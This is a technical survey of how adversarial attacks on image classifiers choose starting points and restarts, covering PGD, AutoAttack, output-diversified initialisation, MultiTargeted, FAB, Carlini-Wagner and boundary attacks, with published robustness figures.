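Suppose a model misclassifies an image in 0.45% of evaluations, whatever the perturbation. If an attack checks the label once at the end of each run, ten runs have a 4.4% chance of recording an error. If it checks after each of 100 steps, ten runs make 1,000 checks and the chance is 98.9%. Evaluating the clean image the same number of times would give the same chances.

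The rate of 0.45% comes from *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023), by Addepalli, Jain and colleagues. Their classifier draws 100 random feature vectors for each image, takes a majority vote and can decline to answer if the vote is too divided. The rate is their calculated upper bound, over the test images, on the probability that the vote gives a wrong class for an image counted as correct. Most images should have a lower risk.

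In their own test, restarts did not visibly inflate the attack's success. Running the attack ten times instead of once lowered robust accuracy from 54.61% to 54.57% when the model had to answer, and from 67.89% to 67.72% when it could decline. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 had a similarly small effect. Chance errors would be more of a problem in an evaluation with thousands of runs, or with a model that votes over fewer samples.

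Addepalli and colleagues suggest drawing the noise vectors once and reusing them, or taking more samples per vote. Reusing the noise makes the classifier deterministic and restores the usual meaning of a restart. However, an attack can then exploit that particular noise, so the result may not apply to a deployed model that draws new noise each time. For such a model, an evaluator can save each apparently successful perturbation, test it again on many new draws, and count it as a success only if the model's error rate exceeds a limit set in advance. Evaluating the clean image the same number of times shows how many errors occur without an attack.

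Random noise also makes each gradient less reliable, and restarts do not correct this. Attacks usually compensate by averaging several gradients at every step. AutoAttack's version for randomised models averages 20 and makes one run with each of two losses. The standard version checks whether a classifier is random before the attacks begin. AutoAttack added automatic checks in September 2021, according to the copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms.

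### AutoAttack's settings and the ranking of models

AutoAttack relies on different attacks more than on repeated runs of the same one. For each norm, its standard version uses these APGD settings:

| Norm | Runs with cross-entropy | Targeted runs |
|---|---|---|
| L_infinity and L_2 | 1 | 9, one for each of nine wrong classes |
| L_1 | 5 | 5, one for each of five wrong classes |

An image that survives all of these has been through ten APGD runs, whichever of the three norms is used. On CIFAR-10, the nine targets cover every wrong class. The suite then runs a targeted version of FAB once for each of nine classes, and Square Attack once with 5,000 queries. Each attack runs only on the images that survived the previous ones.

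AutoAttack's larger "plus" version uses five runs for its untargeted APGD and FAB attacks. The "custom" version, in which the user lists the attacks, also defaults to five runs of untargeted APGD, so two papers can list the same attacks and still use different numbers of restarts. The APGD defaults in Torchattacks are much weaker, with one run of 10 steps, compared with 100 steps per run in AutoAttack.

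Ten runs with different targets can be more useful than ten identical ones, because each target changes the loss surface. But ten runs are still few if successful starts are rare. Even if each run had probability p = 0.001 of succeeding on an image, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 1%.

More restarts can change which of two models appears more robust. In Mosbach and colleagues' digit experiment, adversarial training with logit pairing scored 1.1 points higher than plain adversarial training after one run, but 2.3 points lower after 10,000. With 1,000 test images, neither gap is conclusive. If the two models had been tested on different random images, sampling alone would typically shift the difference between their scores by 1 to 1.5 points. Still, the 3.4-point change is large enough that a small lead after a single run is poor evidence of a better defence.

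Rankings were more stable in the 2025 study of differential attention, where using three starts per input did not change the order of the two kinds of attention at small thresholds. The main comparison used models without adversarial training. The study did not use restarts to repeat its closest comparison, in which success rates were 38.66% and 38.57% on small ImageNet pictures at a threshold of 2/255.

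In Durgule's 2026 evaluation, which used three runs of 20 steps, the two adversarially trained models had robust accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24% at a threshold of 0.2. More restarts are very unlikely to reverse a 60-point gap between two adversarially trained models. At a threshold of 0.1, the accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%. This 2.3-point gap is smaller than the change that 10,000 runs produced between the two digit models, so three runs are not enough to settle which model is more robust at that threshold.

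## Using the model's outputs to choose starting points

Extra restarts help only if they lead the attack to points that earlier runs did not reach. Independent random starts are far apart in pixel values, but a classifier can give them almost identical logits, so the runs may all move towards the same wrong class. Several attacks therefore use the model to choose each run's starting point or initial direction.

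### Why different pixels can give the same logits

Random noise barely changes the logits for the same reason that it barely changes the loss. If a logit's gradient has coordinates of equal magnitude, its values at two independent uniform L_infinity starts on a CIFAR-10 image typically differ by only about 1.5% of the largest change an allowed perturbation could cause.

Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, drew ten uniform starts for each of 100 images and compared their logits on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. The average distance between the logits of two starts was 0.38. Two PGD steps from each start raised it only to 0.43, presumably because the loss gradient pointed in much the same direction from all of them. Their own method, output-diversified initialisation, raised it to 6.41, about 17 times the distance for uniform noise.

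### Two steps along a random mix of logits

Output-diversified initialisation draws a random weight for each class and takes two gradient steps that increase the weighted sum of the logits. For a classifier with C classes and logits f_1 to f_C, it works as follows:

```
1.  x = random point within the threshold
2.  w = C random weights, each uniform between −1 and 1
3.  repeat twice:
4.      G = gradient of w_1·f_1(x) + … + w_C·f_C(x)
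5.      v = G / ‖G‖_2
6.      x = P(x + η · sign(v))      for L_infinity
        x = P(x + η · v)            for L_2
7.  run the attack from x
```

P is the projection onto the allowed set. Each restart draws new weights, and the procedure does not use the correct label. Dividing by ‖G‖_2 does not change the signs, but it makes the L_2 step exactly η long. Tashiro and colleagues usually set η = ε under L_infinity, so two steps are enough to cross the ball.

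Take an image with three pixel values and three classes, of which class 1 is correct. Suppose that the logits are linear and have these gradients:

- class 1: (3, −1, 1)
- class 2: (−1, 3, 2)
- class 3: (0, −4, −1)

The weights (−0.4, 0.8, 0.2) give G = (−2, 2, 1), which has length 3. An L_infinity step of size ε is ε · (−1, 1, 1), and it changes the three logits by −3ε, +6ε and −5ε. An L_2 step of size ε is ε · (−2/3, 2/3, 1/3), and it changes them by about −2.3ε, +3.3ε and −3ε.

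On the next restart, the weights might be (−0.5, −0.6, 0.8). G is now (−0.9, −4.5, −2.5), and the L_infinity step lowers all three pixel values by ε. The logits change by −3ε, −4ε and +5ε. If classes 2 and 3 had equal logits at the clean image, the first run would start with class 2 ahead of class 3, and the next with class 3 ahead.

Some draws move the starting point towards the correct class. With ten classes, that class receives the largest weight in one draw out of ten on average. Tashiro and colleagues found that the first output-diversified run was sometimes weaker than a run from uniform noise, and that the method's advantage appeared with more restarts. It is therefore a poor choice for a single-run evaluation.

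### Results at equal computation

Tashiro and colleagues tested the method on Mądry's adversarially trained models for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and on an ImageNet model with layers that denoise its internal features. They ran PGD 20 times per image with the margin loss, the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the correct class's logit. To keep the computation equal, they ran two fewer PGD steps after the method's two initial steps. The schedules were all long enough to cross the ball from a badly placed start.

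They also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest successful L_2 perturbation, ten times on each image. They did not deduct the two steps for this attack, which is so long that two more steps add very little.

| Model | PGD, uniform starts | PGD, output-diversified | Carlini-Wagner, random starts | Carlini-Wagner, output-diversified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.31% | 90.21% | 2.27 | 2.25 |
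| CIFAR-10 | 46.06% | 44.45% | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| ImageNet | 43.5% | 42.3% | 1.58 | 1.32 |

The PGD columns give robust accuracy, and the Carlini-Wagner columns give the mean L_2 size of the smallest perturbation found. The 1.61-point gain on CIFAR-10 is far larger than the variation of about 0.02 points between trials. But the uniform baseline could have been stronger. Mądry's public leaderboard listed 45.21% for the same CIFAR-10 model after only ten runs of 20 steps, and the gain is about 0.8 points when measured against that figure. The Carlini-Wagner attack on ImageNet had the largest relative improvement, with a 16% smaller mean perturbation.

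The method is not sensitive to its settings. On another CIFAR-10 model, Tashiro and colleagues tried between 2 and 16 initial steps of various sizes, and mean robust accuracy stayed between 44.42% and 44.47%.

The choice of start mattered much more for some published defences. Tashiro and colleagues tested six CIFAR-10 models with one run from a uniform start, 20 runs from uniform starts and 20 runs from output-diversified starts. One model's robust accuracy was 59.69% after the single run, 56.49% after the 20 uniform starts and 39.52% after the 20 output-diversified starts. It ranked third of the six under uniform starts but last under output-diversified starts. For the other five models, output-diversified starts lowered robust accuracy by 0.8 to 4.5 percentage points.

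### Why handwritten digits gain so little

Tashiro and colleagues suggest that the digit model gained little because it is less non-linear than the other two. They argue that variety in the pixels predicts variety in the logits less well in a more non-linear network, so their method has more to correct.

In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) report measurements that count against this explanation. They collected the gradients of the logits at 100 random points around each of several test images. On robust CIFAR-10 models, the gradients lay mostly along a few directions, as they would in a nearly linear model. Mądry's digit model was much less linear within its larger threshold of 0.3.

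A better explanation is that directing the starts adds little when the loss surface is already rough, because uniform starts then lead to different maxima anyway. In a nearly linear model, uniform starts tend to follow the same path, so a push in the logits makes more difference. Nobody has tested this directly, and the settings may also have contributed. Two steps of 0.3 are crude in such a large ball, and Tashiro and colleagues switched to 50 steps of 0.05 when they tuned the attack for digits.

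### A different target class for each run

Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack varies the loss instead of the starting point. Each run begins at a random point and, like AutoAttack's targeted runs, targets one wrong class t. It maximises f_t − f_y, where y is the correct class.

The MultiTargeted paper illustrates the method's advantage over random restarts with a single pixel value and a linear classifier with three classes. Moving left makes class 2 overtake the correct class, while moving right raises the score of class 1 but never enough to overtake it. The margin loss uses the highest-scoring wrong class, so it rises in both directions from a minimum at the clean input. A random start has a 50% chance of being on the left, so at least one of two runs succeeds with a probability of 75%. MultiTargeted uses one of its two runs to target class 2, and that run always succeeds because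 f_2 − f_y, the score of class 2 minus that of the correct class, rises to the left from every starting point.

For any linear classifier and any convex allowed set, including the L_infinity, L_2 and L_1 balls cut by the image box, C − 1 runs, each maximising a different f_t − f_y, are certain to find an error if one exists. This is because each difference is linear and so has no local maximum worse than the global one. In a million random one-dimensional problems with three classes, two runs of ordinary PGD found 96.16% of the possible errors. The rate fell to 92.39% when only one wrong class was within reach, which is more typical of a robust model.

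Real networks are only partly linear, so the results vary. On Mądry's CIFAR-10 model, 180 ordinary PGD runs of 1,000 steps reduced robust accuracy to 44.51%, while MultiTargeted reduced it to 44.05% with the same number of steps. On the digit model, ordinary PGD was stronger, reducing robust accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted.

A tuned version of output-diversified PGD reduced the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 44.00% with 3,000 steps per image. Gowal and colleagues' best single attack, which alternates target classes with the margin loss, needed 200,000 steps to reach 44.03%. The real difference in steps needed is probably smaller, because Gowal and colleagues also found that extra steps and restarts stopped helping at some point, and they were trying to minimise accuracy rather than the number of steps.

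Tashiro and colleagues also replaced the random weights with MultiTargeted's loss for the two initial steps only. PGD then did slightly better than with output-diversified starts: 44.33% against 44.45% on CIFAR-10, 42.2% against 42.3% on ImageNet and 89.95% against 90.21% on digits. Diversified starts may therefore help PGD simply by directing different runs towards different classes. On ImageNet, however, targeted starts gave the Carlini-Wagner attack a mean perturbation of 2.30, worse than the 1.58 from random noise.

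### Starts from interval bounds and from earlier successes

The Interval Attack, published in 2019, chooses starting points with symbolic interval propagation, which bounds a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. It lowered the accuracy of Mądry's digit model to 88.42%, a record until Gowal and colleagues' tuned PGD lowered it to 88.21%. Since tuned PGD is stronger on that model and, according to Tashiro and colleagues, the Interval Attack does not scale to large models, there is little reason to use it to choose starting points now.

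In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) learn the starting directions from the model under test. They ran output-diversified PGD with 50 restarts on 11 defences and recorded the weights that led to successful attacks. These weights were not evenly distributed. On some models, successful starts tended to lower the logit of the correct class and raise that of the wrong class the model ended up predicting, as one would expect. On others, they raised both logits, or raised the correct one and lowered the wrong one. Liu and colleagues suspect gradient masking in these cases.

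Their attack uses random weights in its first run and adds up the weights of the successes, class by class. In later runs, the signs of these sums guide two of the weights:

- The correct class gets a weight between −0.5 and 0.1 if its sum is negative, or between −0.1 and 0.5 if it is positive.
- One randomly chosen wrong class gets −0.8 or 0.8, with the sign of its sum.
- All other weights remain uniform between −1 and 1.

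To check that the direction mattered, Liu and colleagues also tried the reverse of the learned directions. Each attack made five runs of 30 steps, and these are five of the 11 results for robust accuracy:

| Defence | Reversed | Random weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 59.81% | 59.80% | 59.63% |
| Hendrycks, pre-trained | 55.48% | 55.11% | 54.96% |
| Feature scattering | 40.90% | 38.68% | 38.29% |
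| Adversarial interpolation | 55.47% | 42.52% | 40.01% |
| Regularization | 24.82% | 9.99% | 7.75% |

Learned weights did best on all 11 models, but on seven of them they beat random weights by only 0.10 to 0.18 points. The starting direction mattered greatly for only a few defences, where a bad choice made the result up to 15 points worse.

Adding learned starts to MultiTargeted lowered robust accuracy by 0.09 to 0.40 percentage points on three models and by 12.5 points, from 50.92% to 38.41%, on the feature-scattering model. Learning explains little of the large drop, because ordinary PGD with random output-diversified starts lowered accuracy to 38.56% on the same model. The MultiTargeted attack in this test was also weaker than usual because it targeted only three classes instead of all nine.

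On average over nearly 50 models, the complete Adaptive Auto Attack lowered robust accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points more than AutoAttack, with about a tenth of the forward passes. Much of the reduction in passes may come from a feature other than the choice of starting points, which drops the images that look hardest to break and uses the steps on the rest.

### When the loss misleads almost every start

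*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) also covers feature scattering and adversarial interpolation, and explains why ordinary restarts fail on such models. The gradient of the margin loss is the sum of two parts, one that raises the highest wrong logit and one that lowers the correct logit. If the two conflict and one is much larger, the attack follows the larger part, even where the smaller one alone would lead to an error. This can happen across much of the ball, so a new random start often has the same problem.

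Label smoothing is one cause. It trains a model to spread some probability evenly over the wrong classes, which shrinks the gradients of their logits. When Ma and colleagues added it to standard adversarial training, robust accuracy under PGD rose from 45.32% to 51.15%. Under their own attack, it barely changed, from 44.70% to 44.54%, so the model had not become more robust.

The margin-decomposition attack by Ma and colleagues splits each 100-step run into two stages. After a uniform random start, the first 20 steps use only one part of the margin loss, and runs alternate between raising the highest wrong logit and lowering the correct one. The other 80 steps use the full margin loss. The step size starts at 2ε in each stage and gradually falls to zero. Ma and colleagues describe the first stage as a form of initialisation.

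They also gave PGD 100 random restarts of 400 steps each, or 40,000 gradient steps for every image that survived. The table compares the resulting robust accuracy with that of other attacks on four CIFAR-10 defences at a threshold of 8/255:

| Defence | PGD, 100 × 400 steps | MultiTargeted | Output-diversified PGD | Margin decomposition | Targeted APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 70.70% | 66.30% | 50.85% | 45.07% | 37.53% |
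| Feature scattering | 64.10% | 43.37% | 44.89% | 42.16% | 37.29% |
| Sensible training | 56.00% | 48.40% | 46.32% | 39.91% | 35.94% |
| Bilateral training | 64.08% | 57.51% | 44.73% | 39.39% | 38.55% |

PGD with 100 restarts overestimated robustness by at least 16 to 26 points. It was run on 1,000 random test images and the other attacks on the full test set, but a sample of that size would typically be off by only about 1.5 points. The two targeted attacks used about ten times as many steps as output-diversified PGD and margin decomposition.

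Margin decomposition beat output-diversified PGD on all 17 models in the study. Its opening stage cannot explain the whole advantage, because it also used large, shrinking steps while output-diversified PGD used small, fixed ones. A test on the adversarial-interpolation model also suggests that using the separate losses matters more than using them at the start. In its normal form, the attack fooled the model on 45.18% of images, compared with 44.53% without the second stage and 43.17% with the stages in reverse order.

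### Whether better losses make diversified starts unnecessary

Some attacks get similar gains without a random start. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) starts PGD at the clean input and switches between two losses. Switching between cross-entropy and the margin loss lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.05 points compared with a single loss. Replacing the margin loss with APGD's scale-free version increased the reduction to 1.39 points.

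*Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (Yamamura, Sato and colleagues, 2022) changes the direction of the steps instead. Its attack combines the current gradient with the previous direction and starts at the centre of the allowed set, which is the clean image except where pixels are nearly black or white. A single 100-step run matched or beat five 100-step APGD runs on about three quarters of 64 robust models.

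The reason seems to be that the new attack changes its target class more often. Both attacks used the margin loss, which can switch to another wrong class at any step. In the CIFAR-10 tests, APGD switched at least once on only 1.36% of images, compared with 42.47% for the new attack. Where the new attack succeeded and APGD failed, the two targeted different classes in 96.14% of cases. A follow-up paper, *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Yamamura, Oe and colleagues, 2024), increases the distance between successive points to make the outputs even more varied. Variety in the logits therefore remains useful, but an attack can create it during a run as well as at the start.

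*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) combines margin decomposition with a loss based on class probabilities instead of logits. One run of 100 steps came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on all 29 models tested, in about 3% of the time. On the ten CIFAR-10 models, the new loss alone lowered robust accuracy under PGD by 0.03 to 0.75 points compared with the best older loss. Adding margin decomposition's two stages and their step schedule lowered it by another 0.7 to 1.1 points. The opening stage may therefore still be useful with a good loss, although the experiment does not separate its effect from that of the schedule.

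Using different target classes also continued to help. When Xie and colleagues ran targeted APGD after their own attack, robust accuracy fell by up to another 0.52 points. Their comparison of individual attacks did not include output-diversified starts, so it does not measure what those would add.

The closest evidence from 2026 is indirect. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) studies gradient-free attacks and fixes one wrong class as the target early in the search. With cross-entropy, this raised Square Attack's success rate on an ImageNet-type network from 85.0% to 98.0%. With the margin loss, the rate was 98.7% with or without a fixed target, because that loss already targets the leading wrong class at every step. A gradient attack may still need help choosing its target, since APGD with the same kind of loss hardly ever changed targets.

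Output-diversified starts are unlikely to change the result much on a standard adversarially trained model if the evaluator already runs AutoAttack, with its nine target classes. They are more useful with plain PGD, where they take two steps per run and can reveal that a defence's robustness was badly overestimated. But targeted APGD found many more errors on the four models with imbalanced gradients, so diversified starts do not replace a better loss and step schedule.

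These experiments did not test output-directed starts under L_1. Tashiro and colleagues tested L_infinity and L_2, while Gowal and colleagues tested only L_infinity and left the other norms for future work. An L_1 version could move only the pixels with the largest weighted gradients, which would make the starts sparse and their logits varied. A fair test with APGD would also have to hold the sparsity of the first updates constant.

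## Starting points for attacks that seek the smallest perturbation

A random start can worsen the result of a minimum-norm attack, because the attack seeks the smallest perturbation and any noise left at the end makes the perturbation larger. Leftover noise doesn't affect PGD's result in this way, because PGD uses a fixed threshold and every successful perturbation within the ball counts the same.

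Suppose the smallest L_2 perturbation that fools a model has length 0.6. In an image with thousands of pixel values, a random start of length 0.3 is almost perpendicular to it. If an attack added that perturbation to the random start without removing any of the initial noise, the total length would be √(0.6² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.67, which is 12% more than necessary. With initial noise of length 0.6, the total would be about 0.85, which is 41% more.

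Some attacks avoid this problem by starting at the clean image. Others scale the noise to the best perturbation found so far and gradually remove the noise, and still others start at an image that the model already misclassifies and move towards the clean one.

### Starting at the clean image

DeepFool, published in 2016, treats the classifier as linear at the clean image and calculates the distance to the nearest decision boundary, where the correct class and a wrong class have equal scores. Under L_2, this distance is

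(f_y − f_s) / ‖gradient of f_y − f_s‖_2,

where f_y is the logit of the correct class and f_s that of the wrong class. If the correct class leads by 3 and the gradient of the lead has length 5, the estimate is 0.6. DeepFool moves that far, recalculates at the new point and stops at the first error. Croce and Hein note in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that it has no restarts and no pull back towards the clean image, so it typically goes farther than it needs to.

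DDN (decoupling direction and norm), an L_2 attack from 2018, also starts at the clean image but needs an initial radius. After each gradient step, it rescales the perturbation to the current radius, which shrinks after a success and grows after a failure. If the radius changes by 5% per step, reaching a radius of 0.6 takes 62 steps from 0.03 and 32 steps from 3, so a poor initial radius can waste much of a short run.

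In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) tried five initial radii between 0.03 and 3, with two run lengths. On a digit classifier trained for provable robustness, choosing the best setting for each image instead of one for all images lowered DDN's median perturbation from 1.15 to 0.79. On Mądry's CIFAR-10 model, the median fell only from 0.66 to 0.64. The run length also varied, so the radius may not explain the whole difference.

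The Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) attack needs no initial radius. It starts with both the perturbation and the limit on its size at zero, then sets the limit using the same linear estimate as DeepFool, which gives 0.6 in the example. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) keeps this zero initialisation.

The elastic-net attack, which researchers use mainly for L_1, penalises both the L_1 norm and the squared L_2 norm of the perturbation. It starts at the clean image, and its updates reset any change smaller than the L_1 weight β to zero, so adding dense noise to the start would make little difference. With β = 0.01, the updates would erase about 92% of the changes in a uniform L_1 start of norm 12 on a CIFAR-10 image.

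A linear estimate at the clean image is unreliable if the model is nearly flat there. If the gradient in the DeepFool example had length 0.05 instead of 5, the estimated distance would be 60, which is more than the distance of 55 between a completely black and a completely white CIFAR-10 image.

### Scaling random starts to the best result so far

FAB combines a clean start with random ones:

```
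1.  best = infinity
2.  for run = 1, 2, ..., r:
3.      first run:   start at x
4.      later runs:  start at a random point at distance min(best, ε)/2 from x
5.      follow the decision boundary and update best
```

FAB measures distance in the norm it minimises, so its random starting points lie on an L_infinity, L_2 or L_1 sphere. The user supplies ε, mainly as a fallback for images on which no run has succeeded yet.

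In an example with ε = 1, the first run finds an L_2 perturbation of norm 0.6, so the next run starts at distance 0.3. If that run finds one of norm 0.5, the third starts at distance 0.25. If the first run instead finds nothing, the second starts at distance 0.5. With a smaller ε, the pseudocode and the paper's text disagree. For ε = 0.5 and a best norm of 0.6, the pseudocode gives a distance of 0.25, but the text uses ε only if no run has succeeded, so the distance is 0.3.

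FAB also has two ways to remove the noise. At each iteration, it projects both its current point and the clean image onto the estimated decision boundary, then takes a weighted average of the two projections, with a weight of up to 10% on the clean image's projection. Whenever the new point is misclassified, FAB also moves it 10% of the way back to the clean image. On a linear classifier, these rules would shrink a random component of 0.3 to about 0.04 in ten iterations. A random start can therefore help FAB only if it leads to a different part of the boundary.

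Croce and Hein compared 10 and 100 runs on six models for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, at five thresholds each. The table gives the average robust accuracy over these 30 cases and the largest gap, in percentage points, between FAB and the best attack in any one case:

| Norm | Average, 10 runs | Average, 100 runs | Largest gap, 10 runs | Largest gap, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_infinity | 46.18% | 45.47% | 20.3 | 17.1 |
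| L_2 | 36.41% | 35.57% | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| L_1 | 33.26% | 29.46% | 21.8 | 1.6 |

The extra runs helped most under L_1, though the benefit varied between cases. The largest gap fell from 21.8 to 1.6 points, so the extra runs must have lowered robust accuracy by at least 20 points in one of the 30 cases. They also increased the running time tenfold, from 20 minutes to almost three and a half hours for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

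A second experiment, on an adversarially trained digit model under L_infinity, compared a single run from the clean image with 100 runs, with the rest of the attack unchanged. The restarts lowered robust accuracy further, whether or not FAB used its pull towards the clean image. Both experiments measure the value of more starts, but not whether half the best norm is a better starting distance than other fractions, such as a quarter or the whole of it.

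The nine targeted FAB runs in the standard version of AutoAttack all start at the clean image and differ in their target class.

### How the Carlini-Wagner attacks restart

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), by Carlini and Wagner, recommends running its L_2 attack from several random starts near the original image, with a fixed number of gradient steps from each. The starts are drawn uniformly from a ball whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. For a CIFAR-10 image, nearly all points in this ball lie close to its surface, so if the best perturbation has norm 0.6, the next start is nearly 0.6 from the image, about twice as far as in FAB. The attack minimises the squared norm of the perturbation plus a weighted classification loss, so the norm term gradually removes the initial noise.

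The Carlini–Wagner attack cannot start exactly at the clean image if some pixels are black or white. It replaces each pixel value x_i with (tanh(w_i) + 1)/2 and optimises w_i, which keeps every value between 0 and 1. Black and white pixels correspond to infinite w_i, and the derivative of x_i with respect to w_i, 2x_i(1 − x_i), is zero at both values. An implementation must first move these pixels slightly inside the range. This affects most pixels in an image of a handwritten digit but few in a typical photograph.

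The L_infinity version needs a different method because the norm depends only on the largest change. Minimising it directly would push down one pixel at a time. The attack instead penalises every change above a limit τ:

c · loss + the sum over all i of max(|δ_i| − τ, 0).

The attack lowers τ, its limit on the size of each change, in rounds until it can no longer find a solution, as *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes. Each round can start from the previous round's solution, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) calls a warm start. If a round with τ = 0.10 ends with changes of up to 0.09, the next round, with τ = 0.08, starts from that perturbation and only has to reduce the changes above 0.08.

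Warm starts save computation but do not make the search more varied. If the first round leads to a poor part of the decision boundary, later rounds are likely to stay there, and only a separate run from another start offers a chance of reaching a better part. Such runs can start from random points, but output-diversified starts gave the L_2 attack smaller perturbations on all three models in tests by Tashiro and colleagues.

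### Starting from a misclassified image

Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, reversed the direction of the search. Their attack adapts an earlier method that sees only the model's labels. It starts at an image that the model already misclassifies, usually far from the clean one, and works as follows:

1. Find an image to which the model gives a different label from the clean image's. It can be random noise, a real image from another class or the result of another attack.
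2. Search the straight line between this image and the clean one for the decision boundary, halving the interval up to ten times.
3. Use the gradient to estimate the direction of the boundary at the current point.
4. Take the step along the boundary that brings the point closest to the clean image, within a limited step length and the image box.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

If the starting image is at an L_2 distance of 10 from the original, halving the interval between them ten times locates the boundary to within about 0.01. In their experiments, Brendel and colleagues started from the closest image, by L_2 distance, that the model labelled differently from the original.

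Brendel et al. (2019) argue that gradients are most reliable near the decision boundary, whereas an attack that starts near the clean image may first have to cross a region where the gradients mislead it. Their results fit this argument. On Mądry's digit model, their attack found a median L_2 perturbation of 1.15, compared with 1.59 for DDN and 3.24 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. On Mądry's CIFAR-10 model, where masked gradients are less of a problem, the medians were 0.72, 0.73 and 0.75, in the same order. But the attacks differ in much more than their starting points, so these results don't isolate the effect of the starting point.

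Later results are evidence against a general advantage for misclassified starts. In the comparison by Pintor and colleagues, the boundary attack found a slightly smaller median L_infinity perturbation than FMN on Mądry's digit model, 0.330 against 0.339. They suggest that flat regions around the clean images may have hindered FMN's first steps, but a bad clean start cannot be the whole explanation, because they ran every FMN setting from both the clean image and a misclassified one and kept the better result for each image. On the provably trained digit classifier, DDN started at the clean image and found a median L_2 perturbation of 0.79, about half of the boundary attack's 1.61.

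Pintor and colleagues ran FMN in pairs that differed only in the starting point, which would have been a good test of its effect, but they did not report the two sets of results separately. They say a misclassified start can greatly speed up the attack, but their figures do not show by how much.

### When the attack finds no misclassified start

Noise is a convenient starting image because it requires no dataset, but a model may give nearly all noise images the same label. If it labels them all as frogs, an attack on a photograph of a frog can't start from noise, because it needs a starting image that the model doesn't label as a frog.

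Croce and Hein encountered this problem in their 2021 tests of L_1 attacks on CIFAR-10. The boundary attack crashed because its search through uniform noise found no misclassified image, so they started it from random photographs in CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Starting from CIFAR-10 photographs did not give better results, so the attack does not seem to need images from the model's own dataset.

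Cinà and colleagues found that the original program crashes unless every image in a batch has a misclassified starting point. With batches of 128 images, as in their CIFAR-10 tests, even a 1% failure rate per image would crash the program on 72% of batches.

The Foolbox version did not crash in this way, but it fooled the CIFAR-10 models on only 38% of images under L_1 and L_2 and 43% under L_infinity. These rates count perturbations of any size, so any misclassified starting image would have been a success. Almost all the failures must therefore come from the search for a starting image. Under L_2, the attack averaged 624 forward passes but only 36 gradient computations, which supports this explanation because every step along the boundary needs a gradient. The attack ranks among the worst in this benchmark mainly because of how it searches for a starting image.

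With photographs as starts, the same attack was competitive in Croce and Hein's tests, especially when it had several. The table gives robust accuracy at an L_1 threshold of 12 for the six models in the earlier comparison with SLIDE:

| Model | One start, 100 steps | Ten starts, 100 steps each |
|---|---|---|
| Rice, L_2 | 35.2% | 24.2% |
| Augustin, L_2 | 42.1% | 32.9% |
| Carmon, L_infinity | 18.7% | 10.4% |
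| Maini, all three norms | 50.7% | 47.7% |
| Croce and Hein, L_1 | 62.4% | 59.9% |
| Xiao, masked gradients | 72.6% | 59.3% |

Across the study's 12 models, using ten starts lowered robust accuracy by an average of 7.0 points for the boundary attack and 4.4 points for SLIDE. More computation alone does not explain the boundary attack's gain, because ten runs of 100 steps also gave much better results than its default single run of 1,000 steps.

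The starting image probably matters so much because it determines which part of the boundary the attack follows, and often which wrong class it reaches. If each of the nine wrong classes is equally likely, ten random images cover about six of them on average. Covering several classes would give the same benefit that targeted attacks get by assigning a class to each run, but Croce and Hein did not record the classes.

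Brendel and colleagues also varied the number of repetitions. Using one hyperparameter setting instead of eight made their attack about 4% worse, and doing this while also cutting the repetitions from five to one made it 15% to 19% worse. PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack worsened by similar amounts. This is weaker evidence about starting points than Croce and Hein's result, because choosing the closest differently labelled image gives the same start each time unless the set of candidate images changes.

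### Random starts across norms

The component study by Sheatsley and colleagues tests random starts more directly, by comparing attacks with and without them. It covers L_0, L_2 and L_infinity, but not L_1, on seven datasets that include images, network traffic and malware. Each attack is scored by how closely it follows the lowest accuracy that any of the 576 attacks achieved at each budget. Of 83 statistically significant comparisons on models without adversarial training, 51 (61%) favoured a random start. This is only a modest preference, and the comparisons are not independent because many reuse the same attacks under different conditions.

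On adversarially trained models, the preference sometimes reversed. For one network-intrusion dataset, attacks without a random start did better in 65% of pairs, compared with 32% on the ordinary model. For the malware dataset, the share rose from 55% to 90%. It also rose from 51% to 92% for attacks that use an optimiser modelled on FAB's backward step.

This is consistent with the gains that Croce and Hein found from FAB's restarts. In the component study, a random start replaces the clean one and spreads uniform noise over the whole budget. FAB first runs from the clean image, then restarts from random points at half the best distance found so far, and keeps the smallest perturbation. An unhelpful random start therefore uses extra computation but cannot make FAB's final perturbation larger.

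Random starts did worst under L_0, where every changed pixel uses the same amount of budget. On handwritten digits, the best L_0 attack had to change only about 10% of the pixels to bring accuracy below 1%. Uniform noise changes every pixel before clipping. About 80% of the pixels are black, and even if clipping restores half of those, about 60% of all pixels remain changed, six times as many as the best attack needs. The attack then changes one pixel per step and has no rule for restoring the others, so most of the unnecessary changes remain. A dense start is less harmful under L_1 because the projection removes small changes. A random start for an L_0 attack would have to change only a few pixels.

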